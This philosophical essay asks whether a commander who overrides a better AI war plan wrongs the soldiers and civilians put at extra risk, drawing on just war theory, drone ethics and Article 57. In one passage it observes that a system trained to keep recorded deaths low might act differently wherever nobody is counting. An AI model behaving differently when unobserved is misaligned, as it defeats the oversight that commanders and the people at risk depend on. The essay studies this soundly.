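# Whether overriding a superior AI strategist would wrong soldiers and civilians

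## What it would mean to wrong someone by rejecting a better plan

Military commanders choose among plans that other people draw up. Software has begun to draw up such plans too, and it might one day do so better than any human staff. This raises the question of what a commander owes the soldiers and civilians in danger if she has a safer plan and does not want to use it. Here, a "superior AI strategist" means an AI system that has been shown to produce war plans that achieve the same aims as human planners' plans, with less expected loss.

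In an invented case, a force of 1,000 soldiers must cross a river. The staff's plan has 50 expected deaths among the soldiers and 20 among civilians. A superior AI strategist proposes a plan with 39.5 expected deaths among the soldiers and 12 among civilians. Both plans would get the force across in time for its mission. The figures are averages over many repetitions of the same crossing, so a single crossing under the AI's plan might kill no soldiers or a hundred. The commander studies both plans and chooses the staff's. Her choice is an override, which means a decision to reject the AI's recommended plan or change it materially. It adds 10.5 expected deaths among her soldiers and 8 among civilians, or 18.5 in total.

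The disputed thesis is that someone who rejects a better plan wrongs the people she exposes to the extra risk. This is a stronger claim than that she decided badly.

### Acting wrongly and wronging someone

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), the philosopher Michael Thompson distinguishes two forms of moral judgement. To say "she did wrong" is to judge one person's act against a standard, whereas "she wronged him" means that she breached a duty she owed him or, from his side, that she violated a right he had against her. Thompson's example of wrongdoing without a victim is a lie told to someone who is prying into matters that are none of his business. The liar has reason to be ashamed but does not seem to have wronged the man who pried.

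According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, when someone breaches a duty owed to another person, that person is the proper recipient of apology and redress and has the power to forgive. If the commander had merely broken an army rule about the use of planning software, her superiors could reprimand her and settle the matter. If she wronged the soldiers, she would owe them an apology, and no general could forgive her on their behalf. An act can be wrong and also wrong a particular person, as *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* illustrates with a broken promise, which wrongs the person to whom it was made.

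To show that the commander wronged the people at the river, the thesis needs more than a general duty on officers to keep losses low. Such a duty would explain why she was wrong to choose a plan with 18.5 more expected deaths, but not why she owed anything to those people in particular. Thompson recounts a similar objection that A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon made to John Rawls's account of promising. Rawls based the duty to keep promises on a fair practice in which everyone takes part, but this gives everyone the same complaint against a promise-breaker and gives the person she let down no complaint of his own. A lower expected death toll can't by itself show that the commander owed the people at the river the better plan, because duties to particular people often hold even when breaking them would save more lives. In another of Thompson's examples, you owe it to Sylvia not to kill her even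 if her organs would save five patients.

The commander's own soldiers are the first who might have a complaint. In *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1981) wrote that a field commander who makes tactical decisions in war is responsible upward, through higher commanders to the sovereign people, and also downward, to "each and every one" of the soldiers under command. The thesis needs a responsibility of the downward kind because it is owed to individuals.

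Civilians near the river are outside the chain of command, so any duty the commander owes them must rest on something other than her authority. Some may be her compatriots and others the enemy's, but nationality need not exclude anyone. On Thompson's view, the duty not to kill holds between any two people. The citizens whom the commander serves, at the top of Walzer's upward line, might complain that she wasted lives and strength they had entrusted to her. Their complaint is the hardest to state as a wrong to each person individually. It looks more like the breach of a public duty, for which she answers to the people as a body.

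### Whether a risk alone can wrong someone

Most of the people at the river will survive under either plan. Whether the survivors also have a complaint depends on whether one person can wrong another just by endangering him. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, starts with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Smith thinks the sleeper would still regard it as a violation of his rights, and notes that a bystander could have used force to prevent it.

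But a right against every risk would be absurdly broad. Making toast would infringe it, because there is a minute risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Limiting the right to high risks creates a different problem, which Smith illustrates with a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump poison in a pond, which puts one neighbour at a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, or in a river, which puts a million people at a one-in-a-million risk each. If the threshold for a high risk lies between those two figures, dumping in the river infringes nobody's right, although the chance that it harms somebody is well over half.

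The crossing has some of this structure. The override raises the average soldier's risk of death from just under 4 per cent to 5 per cent, an increase ten times the risk at the pond, though these averages don't show how each plan spreads the danger within the force. But if the 8 extra civilian deaths fall on a large town, each resident's risk may rise only slightly, and a threshold could mean that nobody is entitled to complain of the eight expected deaths.

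McCarthy drops the threshold and holds that any imposed risk infringes a right, though sufficiently strong reasons can make the infringement permissible. Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, because a wish for toast would be enough to outweigh one. The objection has less force at the river, where the reasons for crossing are serious. McCarthy's view also suits the thesis, because the AI's plan endangers people too, so nobody at the river can claim a crossing free of danger. If the soldiers did not give up the claim when they enlisted, they can claim at most that the commander needs a good reason for the extra percentage point of risk.

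### Consulting, giving reasons and complying

A commander may owe something to the people at risk and still not owe them obedience to a machine's advice. Three duties are in play, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- A duty to consult requires her to obtain and consider the AI's advice before she decides.
- A duty to give reasons requires her to record and defend any departure from that advice.
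- A duty to comply requires her to adopt the plan that the AI recommends.

The commander at the river has read the AI's plan, so she has met any duty to consult. She could meet a duty to give reasons by writing down, say, that the plan relies on a bridge her engineers distrust. Overriding the plan would itself be a wrong only if she had a duty to comply with it.

Many arguments in this field support a duty to consult the AI or to explain rejecting its advice, but seem to support a duty to comply as well. If software notices hazards that tired officers miss, commanders have a reason to read its output, but not to adopt its plan over an objection they can state. If commanders tend to dismiss software out of pride or habit, it makes sense to have them explain themselves. To establish a duty to comply, one has to show that when commanders depart from the AI's advice for reasons they sincerely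 hold, their departures lead to more deaths than they prevent.

The duty to give reasons is the least stable of the three. It is a formality if any sincere reason satisfies it, and nearly a duty to comply if the reason must convince an impartial reviewer that the staff's plan is safer. A workable version probably lies in between and requires a reason that a competent officer could have acted on.

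Breaking a duty wrongs soldiers or civilians only if the duty is owed to them. An officer might owe a written explanation only to her superiors, in which case failing to provide one would wrong no soldier. The strongest version of the thesis says that she has a duty to follow the AI's plan and that she owes this duty to the people in danger. Someone who finds this too strong can still hold that she owes them a duty to consult the plan, and that a commander who never opened it would wrong them.

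### How staffs plan, and what software does for them in 2026

No commander can take in everything that bears on an operation, so armies divide the work. According to a 2026 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, each section of a staff holds part of the information and keeps a "running estimate", which turns raw reports into judgements the commander can use. Planners use these estimates to develop alternative plans, called courses of action. At the river, one course of action might be to cross by night at a ford, and another to cross by day at a bridge under cover of artillery. The commander herself chooses between them and decides how much risk to accept.

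Commanders have always been free to reject a plan that their staff favours, and few people would think that doing so wrongs the soldiers. A superior AI strategist would add evidence, before the operation, that the rejected plan was safer.

Decision-support systems analyse a situation and recommend options but leave the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date them to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Developers now train them on data instead, and the systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action.

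The US Army's COA-GPT is the closest existing system to the AI in the river case. According to an Army release on DVIDS, the American military's media service, the Army Research Laboratory took it to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Officers can draw on a shared map to show their intent, and the software generates and compares options. Its designers want to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. It is still an experimental testbed, and its programme manager, Amar Marathe, said, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI".

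Agent Network is further along. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026, and the announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes software agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department added that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and promised rigorous testing as development and fielding went on. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, plans to start with a framework for the agents and some initial targeting agents within the first year, so the early work concerns targets more than whole operations. (In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office; the department's notice, which the trade site Soldier Systems reprinted, said that existing programmes would continue.)

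ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot introduced in August 2026, has a more modest role. The Department of War offers it for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and logistics, and a defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked it for "text-based work". It shares a platform with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which lets users get "a first, second and third opinion", as the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* puts it. Several opinions are useful to a staff officer, but they complicate any duty to follow an AI's plan. A commander who receives three different plans cannot adopt them all, and needs to know which system, if any, she should defer to.

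All these tools propose plans for a person to decide on, and nobody has shown that any of them is a superior strategist. Officials and vendors do make large claims. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that a current operation, Epic Fury, was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer whether it works but how to scale it up (Stanley 2026). He wasn't asking Congress to judge AI's strategic ability, and he didn't compare human and machine plans. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises speed. Tests of AI planners, such as a two-week Air Force trial discussed in War on the Rocks, have rated whether plans were workable, not whether they would save lives while achieving the same result.

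### What the thesis assumes about the system's aims

The river case stipulates the missing evidence and assumes that the AI pursues the aims its users gave it. Wood and colleagues cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which describes AI as the study of agents that "do the right thing", where the objective we provide defines what is right. Wood and colleagues dislike the phrase because it muddles ethical and legal debate, and the river case supports their view. If the objective covered only deaths on the day of the crossing, a plan that wrecked the town's water supply could score 12 civilian deaths but kill many more people over the following month.

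A system can have a good record without sharing the commander's aims. If one system aims to save lives and another aims to keep recorded deaths low, they will build up the same record as long as somebody records every death, but they will act differently at the first crossing where nobody is counting. The thesis therefore needs two premises, that the system plans better than the staff and that it does so in pursuit of the commander's aims. Past success is much better evidence for the first.

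People who accept both premises still disagree about whether the commander wrongs anyone by overriding the AI. Some argue that she may not order soldiers into lethal danger that does nothing for the mission, and that the override does this. Some also argue that the safer plan is a precaution an attacker owes civilians. Others object to delay, because people die while armed forces hold back a system that would have spared them. On the opposing side, some hold that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a human decision. Others accept that each deferral to the AI may be justified, but warn that enough of them would add up to a war that no human controls.

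## The case from unnecessary risk to soldiers

The best-known argument that commanders owe their soldiers a safer way of doing the same job comes from the debate about drones. In "Moral Predators" (2010), Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that armed forces have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. He based this duty on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022).

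The principle applies when one person, X, orders another, Y, to achieve a good goal, G. Other things being equal, X must choose a means that does not "violate the demands of justice" or "make the world worse". The means must also not expose Y to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve G in some way that less risky means could not.

Each clause limits the duty. Because X gives Y an order, the principle covers officers and their soldiers, but not officers and the civilians near a battle. It applies only to orders with a good goal. "Other things being equal" means that strong enough reasons of another kind can override the duty. The conditions about justice and the state of the world limit what X may do to keep Y safe, so a commander may not protect her infantry by flattening a village. The last clause permits a risk if it helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means could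 not. Soldiers may therefore be ordered to cross open ground to reach the enemy's guns, unless someone could destroy the guns from a distance.

Read literally, the last clause allows too much. In the Second World War, the Japanese navy armed some submarines with Kaitens, torpedoes that volunteers steered to certain death. Olsthoorn notes that these pilots died for a minimal gain in accuracy. The clause would still permit Kaitens, because an ordinary torpedo could not provide that gain. Strawser's own explanation is stricter. He adds that any lethal risk needs "some strong countervailing reason" to justify it, so a commander could not justify ten deaths by a slightly faster crossing.

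The principle makes it wrong for X to give the order, but the thesis requires that X also wrongs Y, which the principle leaves open. Strawser comes closer to supporting that claim when he writes that military and political leaders have a duty to protect someone engaged in a justified act "to the greatest extent possible", so long as the protection doesn't stop that person from acting justly. A duty to protect someone is most naturally read as owed to that person, and this reading fits Walzer's idea that officers are responsible downward to each of their soldiers.

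Strawser needs two more premises to apply the principle to drones, and Jenkins (2014) sets them out in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*. The first is that using a drone instead of conventional forces usually reduces the risk to one's own soldiers. The second is that it usually does so without sacrificing any greater value. It follows that armed forces sometimes have to use drones. Jenkins compares failing to do so with a police department sending a person to defuse a bomb when it has a robot that could do the work. Strawser's own conclusion applies only to just actions, and only where drones can replace crewed aircraft "without a significant loss of capability" (quoted by the philosopher Erich Riesen in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blog of the APA).

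### From drones to plans

The argument carries over to strategy if choosing a plan is like choosing between the officer and the robot. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. A commander who orders soldiers to achieve a good goal may not, other things being equal, expose them to lethal risk that does nothing to help achieve it.
2. A plan is a means of achieving the goal.
3. The AI's plan would achieve the same goal as the staff's plan, with less lethal risk to the soldiers.
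4. The extra risk in the staff's plan therefore does nothing to help achieve the goal.
5. Other things are equal between the two plans.
6. The commander therefore may not choose the staff's plan.

At the river, the extra risk is 10.5 expected deaths among the soldiers. If there are only two plans, the commander is left with the AI's, so the conclusion amounts to a duty to comply. But if her staff proposed a third plan as safe as the AI's, she could choose that one instead, because the principle only forbids needless danger.

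The first premise is hard to deny. When soldiers rightly run extra risks, the risks usually achieve something, though not always something for the mission. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) recounts how an American patrol came under rifle and rocket fire and asked for artillery on the enemy's position. Headquarters refused because Afghan civilians were close by. The refusal left the patrol in more danger and did nothing for its mission, but it spared the civilians a bombardment. Strawser's condition about justice allows for this kind of risk, but the override at the river doesn't protect anyone.

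The second premise is true but incomplete. A drone takes over a mission that somebody has already defined, whereas a plan for a whole operation largely defines the mission by settling which ground to take first, how many troops to hold back and how large a chance of failure to accept. Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024), describes how the Go-playing program AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. In Go this hardly matters, but a general might reasonably accept the slightly lower chance of a large victory if a narrow one would leave the enemy able to attack again next month.

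Suppose the staff's plan had a 95 per cent chance of getting the force across in time, and the AI's plan 93 per cent. In return for the extra danger, the staff's plan would be two percentage points more likely to succeed, and somebody would have to judge whether that was worth 10.5 lives. Strawser's principle includes no rule for weighing lives against the chance of success. A defender of the argument can reply that the commander should state her aims, including the reserve she wants and the chance of failure she will accept, before anyone draws up a plan, so that the plans are means to a fixed end.

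That works for whatever she can state in advance, but officers often find out what they are willing to risk by comparing plans. A commander might realize that she wants to keep some bridging equipment in reserve only when she reads the AI's plan and sees that it uses all of it. The argument works best where one plan is safer and at least as good in every other respect she cares about, as in the river case.

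The third premise is about a particular plan, but the evidence that an AI strategist is superior is about its plans in general. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, gives an example from Iraq, where some units used decision-support software to choose the safest routes for convoys. It once recommended a road on which attackers then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, and the software rated it as one of the safer ones because there had been no recent attacks. Anyone who remembered the road's history would have been right to override the recommendation. Pfaff calls the system "very rudimentary", but even a superior AI strategist would sometimes produce a bad plan, and the plan in front of the commander could be one.

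The premise also treats the soldiers as a single body. Simpson points out that a plan outside the usual human range almost inevitably raises the danger for some of the troops, even if it lowers the total. If the AI's plan doubled the risk to the company that crossed first, that company could say that the staff had a less risky means to the same goal. Applied to each soldier separately, the principle might then condemn both plans. To favour the AI's plan, it has to apply to the force as a whole, and in that case the soldiers with the clearest complaint about an override are those whom the AI's plan would have made safer. (Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make fairness in redistributing risk the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons.)

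### Simpson's duty to comply

Simpson's chapter on AlphaGo contains the most direct statement of the thesis in the literature on military AI. Its title refers to a move that AlphaGo made in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. One of the match judges, a professional player, at first thought the move was bad, but it probably won the game. Simpson expects military AI to propose similar plans that look wasteful or dangerous to a trained officer but work. He concludes that an officer may have to adopt such a plan even if it makes no sense to her.

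His argument begins with soldiers' duty to obey orders. Those who joined a professional army also agreed to run high personal risks on operations. In return, their superiors owe them a duty of care to expose them only to the risks needed to achieve the military's campaign objectives. Commanders must pursue those objectives while minimising the risk to their personnel and to civilians. If the AI's plan would let them do this better, "and this is known within their military", they have "a duty to comply with that recommendation".

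This fills a gap in Strawser's principle. If the duty of care corresponds to the soldiers' duty to obey, it is natural to think it is owed to them. They cannot refuse the danger, so whoever imposes it must be able to justify it to them. Simpson also judges whether a risk is necessary by the needs of the whole campaign, which gives commanders more latitude than Strawser's principle does if G is a single mission. A feint with heavy casualties might contribute nothing to the day's crossing and still help win the war.

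The condition that the plan's superiority "is known within their military" seems to mean that the military knows the system has performed well in testing and in use. Simpson gives the job of establishing this to the institutions that approve the system. On this reading, the duty binds a commander once her own armed forces have vouched for the system in operations like hers, but not an officer who has merely come to believe in the software by herself. The condition can't require the commander to see for herself why the plan is better, because then she would never have to follow the military equivalent of move 37. Nor can it easily require somebody else to know that this particular plan is better, since Simpson thinks nobody can know in advance whether a surprising plan carries less risk.

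Simpson ends with an objection from medical ethics. Several writers on AI diagnosis argue that even when a machine gets better results than a doctor, patients may lose something, such as trust in the doctor or a say in their treatment. A patient might ignore the machine's recommendation because she wants to know what it is based on. Simpson thinks she may accept worse odds for the sake of her autonomy, because she bears the risk. Soldiers on deployment do not get to make such trade-offs. A commander who rejected a safer plan because nobody could explain it to her would be putting their lives at greater risk for the sake of an explanation.

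The contrast is persuasive where only the commander's own preferences are at stake. Medicine even supports it, since a surgeon would wrong her patient if she chose a riskier operation without asking, just because she liked to understand her instruments. But soldiers may have preferences of their own. An army could tell recruits that its officers will sometimes overrule the software and that people will die as a result. Those who joined anyway would have accepted the practice on enlisting, which is when Simpson thinks soldiers give their consent. He could reply that they agreed to high risk but not to needless risk. That reply assumes that the risk of human command is needless, though the recruits might think it worth running. The reply is stronger for conscripts, who had no such choice.

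Explanations can also save lives. An officer in Iraq might have found the error by asking why the software preferred an empty road. If explanations help commanders catch bad plans, or adapt good ones when the enemy does something unexpected, a commander who insists on one is not trading safety for what Simpson calls a "softer" value. His argument applies only where an explanation would not affect losses.

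### Autonomous weapons as a test of the principle

In the 2010 paper, Strawser considered whether the principle would also require using autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, and he found the objections to them strong enough to override it. UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* reports that he saw no "knock-down principle" against drones, but that drones without pilots on the ground scared him.

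In a Blog of the APA post, Riesen argues that Strawser's principle should cover unnecessary moral risk (the risk of becoming culpable) and psychological risk as well as lethal risk, since many soldiers come home with depression, post-traumatic stress or guilt. He thinks autonomous weapons would reduce all of these risks further than any feasible alternative could. He concludes that states would have to deploy such weapons once the weapons complied with the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average.

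To show that moral risk matters by itself, Riesen imagines a decision about whether to strike a house that contains three high-level targets and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers votes in secret. Both are equally likely to decide correctly. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame for a mistake, and he thinks doubling one person's culpability, like doubling their pain, makes it more than twice as bad. On his view, it is better for a hundred people to have one unit of pain each than for one person to have a hundred.

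If the extended principle applied to planning, there would be some reason to use even an AI that was only as good as the staff, because using it would take some of the blame off the commander. But that would give soldiers little reason to complain of an override, since their risk of death would be the same under either plan. Riesen's reason for shifting blame also fits commanders badly, because he wants to move it from young soldiers up the chain of command, and commanders are already some way up.

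Strawser and colleagues later argued that autonomous weapons will always lack the moral judgement that decisions in war require. Riesen replies that weapons are not agents and don't need moral judgement. They carry out judgements people have already made, for instance about what counts as surrender, and only testing can show how reliably they do this.

A planning system is less directly involved in killing than an autonomous weapon, and its user can supply the judgement it lacks. But she can do this only if she may reject its plans. An unconditional duty to comply would remove that option, so someone who shares Strawser's worry about autonomous weapons has a reason to resist the duty, even if he accepts the principle behind it.

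### What could outweigh the extra risk

Strawser's exception shows how much can depend on the words "other things being equal". In the drone debate, Jenkins finds the first two premises uncontroversial and places the dispute in the third, that drones sacrifice no greater value. The most obvious such value is civilian safety. Hall, in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, complains that Strawser puts his emphasis "squarely on the lower risk to U.S. combatants". That complaint would matter if the AI protected soldiers by shifting danger to civilians, but its plan at the river is safer for both.

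Another worry is that safer wars are easier to start. McMahan (2012) observes in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that remote weapons are especially attractive to democratic leaders whose citizens don't want to die for aims that may not be worth it. Van der Linden (2016) argues in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* that drones let politicians resort to force without public sacrifice, and sometimes without a threat large enough to justify it. A planning system that cut losses could have a similar effect. If reducing its soldiers' expected deaths from 50 to 39.5 encouraged a government to order about 27 per cent more operations like the crossing, as many of its soldiers would die as before, and the enemy and the civilians would face more battles. Strawser's condition that the means must not "make the world worse" would then be relevant.

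Riesen replies that the same objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that only evidence can show how far making war safer lowers the threshold for starting one. Jenkins adds that a lower threshold is sometimes welcome, as it might have been in Rwanda in 1994. Adopting a system also differs from following its advice. A legislature might decline to buy the planning system because it feared more wars. The commander at the river is already in a war, and overriding the system will not deter the next government from starting another but will only add to the danger her soldiers face.

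Public opinion might give her a better reason to override the AI. Olsthoorn cites the military ethicist George Lucas, who warns that the harm to a military from public revulsion at riskless killing can outweigh the tactical gains. If people at home or in the war zone felt the same about plans made by machines, following one might damage the campaign. Olsthoorn suggests that armed forces should restrain their use of drones but also explain it better, and an army could treat planning software the same way.

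Strawser demands a strong countervailing reason for any lethal risk, so the person who gives the order must justify the risk. A commander who overrides the AI has to name the value it may have overlooked, and that value has to be worth the extra danger to her soldiers. The mere possibility that the AI overlooked something is not enough. The principle therefore supports a demanding duty to give reasons whenever she departs from a safer plan, but a duty to comply only when she has no good enough reason to depart from it.

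### Soldiers in an unjust war

Strawser held that a drone mission's goal must be just. In a Guardian article that a reader quoted in Crooked Timber's *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012), he wrote that if American policy was unjust, using drones to carry it out was wrong, even if they did less harm than other weapons. First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* quotes him as restricting drones to justified missions "in pursuit of a just cause". An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) suggests that a duty to remove soldiers from danger may seem less compelling if they are following orders to achieve an unjust objective.

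Suppose the force at the river is invading a neighbour that has done nothing to provoke it. Crossing the river is then not a good goal, and the commander should not order it. If she does, the principle does not apply to her choice of plan, even though more of her soldiers would probably die under the staff's plan than under the AI's.

Soldiers on the unjust side of a war still seem to have a claim against a commander who risks their lives unnecessarily. A smuggler who sends his crew out in a leaking boat when he has a sound one wrongs them, even though none of them should be smuggling. And most soldiers didn't choose their war. On a traditional view in just war theory, which Hall illustrates with American soldiers in Vietnam, soldiers are not at fault for fighting on the unjust side. If so, it would be strange for them to lose that claim because their government was in the wrong.

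McMahan rejects that traditional view. Van der Linden reports that McMahan thinks soldiers in a war of aggression have no moral right to kill those who resist them. Keeping such soldiers alive may then help them kill people who have done nothing to deserve it. The figures for the river include the commander's own soldiers and the civilians, but not the enemy's troops. If those troops are defending their country against an unjust attack, they have little reason to welcome a plan that gets more of the attackers across alive.

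Simpson's duty of care avoids the gap, at least as he states it. It rests on command and obedience, which exist in bad armies too, and it refers to the military's campaign objectives without requiring them to be good. The drawback is that it also binds an aggressor's officers. If the commander came to think the invasion was criminal and chose the worse plan to slow it, she would breach her duty to her soldiers. Her duty to the people they were invading might outweigh it, but she could meet both duties by refusing to order the crossing.

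### Whether soldiers have already accepted the risk

Danger is part of a soldier's job. British bomber crews in the Second World War kept flying over Germany knowing they would probably not survive a full tour. If people who join an army accept this much risk, it may seem odd for them to complain about one more percentage point.

According to Olsthoorn, many people in the armed forces deny that risk defines their profession. He quotes an American admiral who never wanted to see a sailor or marine "in a fair fight". People outside the military are more likely to see danger as essential to soldiering, and Olsthoorn finds a serious argument for their view in Walzer. Walzer thinks that merely not intending civilian deaths is too easy. Soldiers should also take care to prevent those deaths and, within limits, accept danger to themselves in doing so, which shows that they are serious about sparing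 civilians.

Olsthoorn himself thinks soldiers are defined by their restraint in using violence. Pilots who fly low over a target show that they accept risk, but if a drone would be safer for both pilots and the people on the ground, insisting on a crewed aircraft might serve only to prove their valour. The override at the river likewise puts both soldiers and civilians in more danger, so Walzer's view that soldiers should accept danger to protect civilians gives no reason to prefer it.

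People can accept a dangerous job without accepting every danger their superiors might impose. A firefighter knows that a burning building may collapse on her, but she hasn't agreed to go in without the breathing apparatus hanging in the truck. Some of the soldiers at the river might trust their own staff more than any software and volunteer for the riskier plan. The principle would allow this, because it restricts only what commanders may order. But the force has to cross under one plan, and the soldiers who would have preferred the safer one would still have a complaint.

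## The case from precautions owed to civilians

The law of armed conflict protects the civilians near the river, whom Strawser's principle doesn't cover. It requires an attacker to take practicable steps to spare civilians even when the attack itself is lawful, and some writers think these steps include using the most discriminating tools the attacker owns. On their view, if a plan counts as such a tool, a commander who rejects the safer plan fails to take a legally required precaution.

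### What an attacker has to do

The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By 2014, 173 states had joined it, but not the United States, Israel or Turkey. States outside a treaty can still have the same duties under customary law, which develops from what states regularly do because they think the law requires it. The international lawyers Sassòli and Quintin note in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (2014) that the United States accepts the article's opening rule as customary.

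Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations, and it sets more specific duties for attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. They must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of means and methods (roughly, weapons and ways of using them) to avoid or at least minimise civilian losses. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger. For example, if two rail junctions carry the same enemy supplies and one is next to a hospital, the attacker must choose the other.

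A separate rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack can pass that test and still break Article 57. Suppose destroying a gun battery on the far bank were important enough to justify ten civilian deaths. A commander who could destroy it after dark with only two civilian deaths would still have to wait, unless waiting meant losing something that mattered.

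Much depends on what "feasible" means. Britain, France, Germany and several other states take it to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, military as well as humanitarian. The United States prefers "practicable", and judges commanders by what was reasonable. The British military manual lists factors a commander should consider, including the urgency of the attack, the intelligence about the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the weather, how close civilians are and the risk to her own troops. Other writers add the size of her staff and the time she has. According to a 2021 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Article 57 is a compromise between military and humanitarian interests, most visibly in the idea of feasibility. Lawyers disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians, but at the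 river the AI's plan is safer for both.

### A safer plan as a precaution

The commander already has the AI's plan, which is expected to kill 12 civilians, compared with 20 under the staff's plan. Adopting the AI's plan seems practicable. If choosing between the plans is a choice of means and methods, she must take the one that minimises civilian losses, and she fails to take a feasible precaution if she overrides it.

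Unlike Strawser's principle, this argument works in an unjust war. Article 57 binds both sides, regardless of which is in the right, and Sassòli and Quintin explicitly include attacks by an aggressor. A family on the far bank could therefore complain about the override even if the crossing were a crime. The commander could not reply that the family had accepted the risk, as she might to soldiers who volunteered.

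It is less clear whether she has wronged the family. A treaty is an agreement between states, so a state that breaks Article 57 primarily breaks its word to other states. The thesis depends on a duty to the people in danger. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, thinks the law of war incorporates Walzer's idea that soldiers must take care to prevent civilian deaths. Plausibly, an army owes this care to the people who will suffer without it. On that view, Article 57 puts into law a duty that armies would have anyway.

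The argument still needs two conditions. The safer plan must be no worse militarily, since military considerations help determine what is feasible, and the commander must know that the plan is safer. Sassòli and Quintin treat "feasible" as an objective standard, but think the law can demand only that the person deciding be certain in her own mind. A commander who honestly doubted the AI's figure of 12 might not have broken the law, even if the figure was right.

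### Whether states had to use precision weapons

Lawyers faced a similar question after the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo campaign, in which American and allied aircraft used precision-guided bombs successfully. Several writers asked whether states that owned such weapons had to use them. Gross reports that most of these writers thought they did not. Frederic Borch, for instance, wrote that planners choosing between guided and "dumb" bombs had more reason than ever to consider civilian losses, but that the law did not require them to choose guided ones. Among the few who disagreed, Human Rights Watch argued after the Gulf War for a duty to use precision weapons in urban areas, and S. W. Belt thought a customary rule requiring this was emerging from Kosovo.

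An expert group at Harvard took the majority's side in its 2009 manual on air and missile warfare. Under the manual's Rule 8, states have no specific obligation to use precision-guided weapons, but in some situations they may need them to meet their other obligations. The manual is not binding. Sassòli, who helped write it, and Quintin think that experts from countries with major air forces had a problematic influence on the drafting, but they agree with this rule.

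As Sassòli and Quintin read the law, no state has to buy precision weapons, but a state that owns them must consider using them when it takes precautions. It may not leave them in storage to save money, but it may reserve a limited stock for targets that are especially important or especially close to civilians. If it could not reserve them, a state with a few guided bombs would have to buy more, even though a state with none would not have to buy any.

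This last excuse does little to help a commander who overrides an AI, because using the AI's plan today does not use up a plan she might need tomorrow. She could say that her staff had no time to check the plan. If true, this would count, because feasibility depends partly on time.

### Gross's duty to use drones

Gross agrees that no treaty or custom requires states to use drones, but he derives a duty to use them from existing legal principles, under which attackers must make a positive effort to reduce harm to civilians. He argues that drones can hit military targets more accurately and kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. Where that is true, using a drone is part of the effort the law already requires.

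Gross doesn't think drones are always the best choice. Precision is unnecessary against troops spread over empty country. In a town, dust or large panes of glass can interfere with the laser that guides a missile, and a helicopter's unguided cannon may then be more accurate. He therefore wants the duty to develop case by case and thinks it is too uncertain for criminal trials, at least at first. Similar caution would suit a planning system that outperforms human staffs on average but not in every kind of operation.

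If every state had to use drones, those without them would have to choose between breaking the law and not fighting, even in self-defence. Gross avoids this by making the duty depend on what a state has. He draws on the legal scholar Gabriella Blum, who points out that trade and environmental law already impose different duties on states with different resources. If planning software came under the same duty, an army with a superior AI strategist would have to keep expected civilian deaths to the 12 in the AI's plan, unless it had a good military reason not to. An army without one could cross with 20 expected civilian deaths without breaking any rule.

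Many lawyers object that the law of war has to bind all parties equally. The law applies in the same way regardless of who started the war, and one side's violations do not excuse the other's. Critics have said that proposals for different rules create "double standards". Behind this is a practical worry that soldiers may be less willing to respect limits their enemy doesn't share. Blum herself thinks it politically unlikely that states would agree to openly different rules for the strong and the weak.

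Gross hopes to get the same result by interpretation. Everyone would have the same duty to take all feasible precautions, but more is feasible for some armies than for others, just as a duty to help a drowning swimmer requires more of someone who has a boat. Sassòli and Quintin mention that a state with accurate weapons may lawfully attack some targets that a state with cruder ones must leave alone, because it can expect to kill fewer civilians. This benefit makes the extra burden fairer. This seems a good answer to the charge of inequality so long as the duty rests on a general word like "feasible", but it would not work for a rule that named drones or AI and applied only to their owners.

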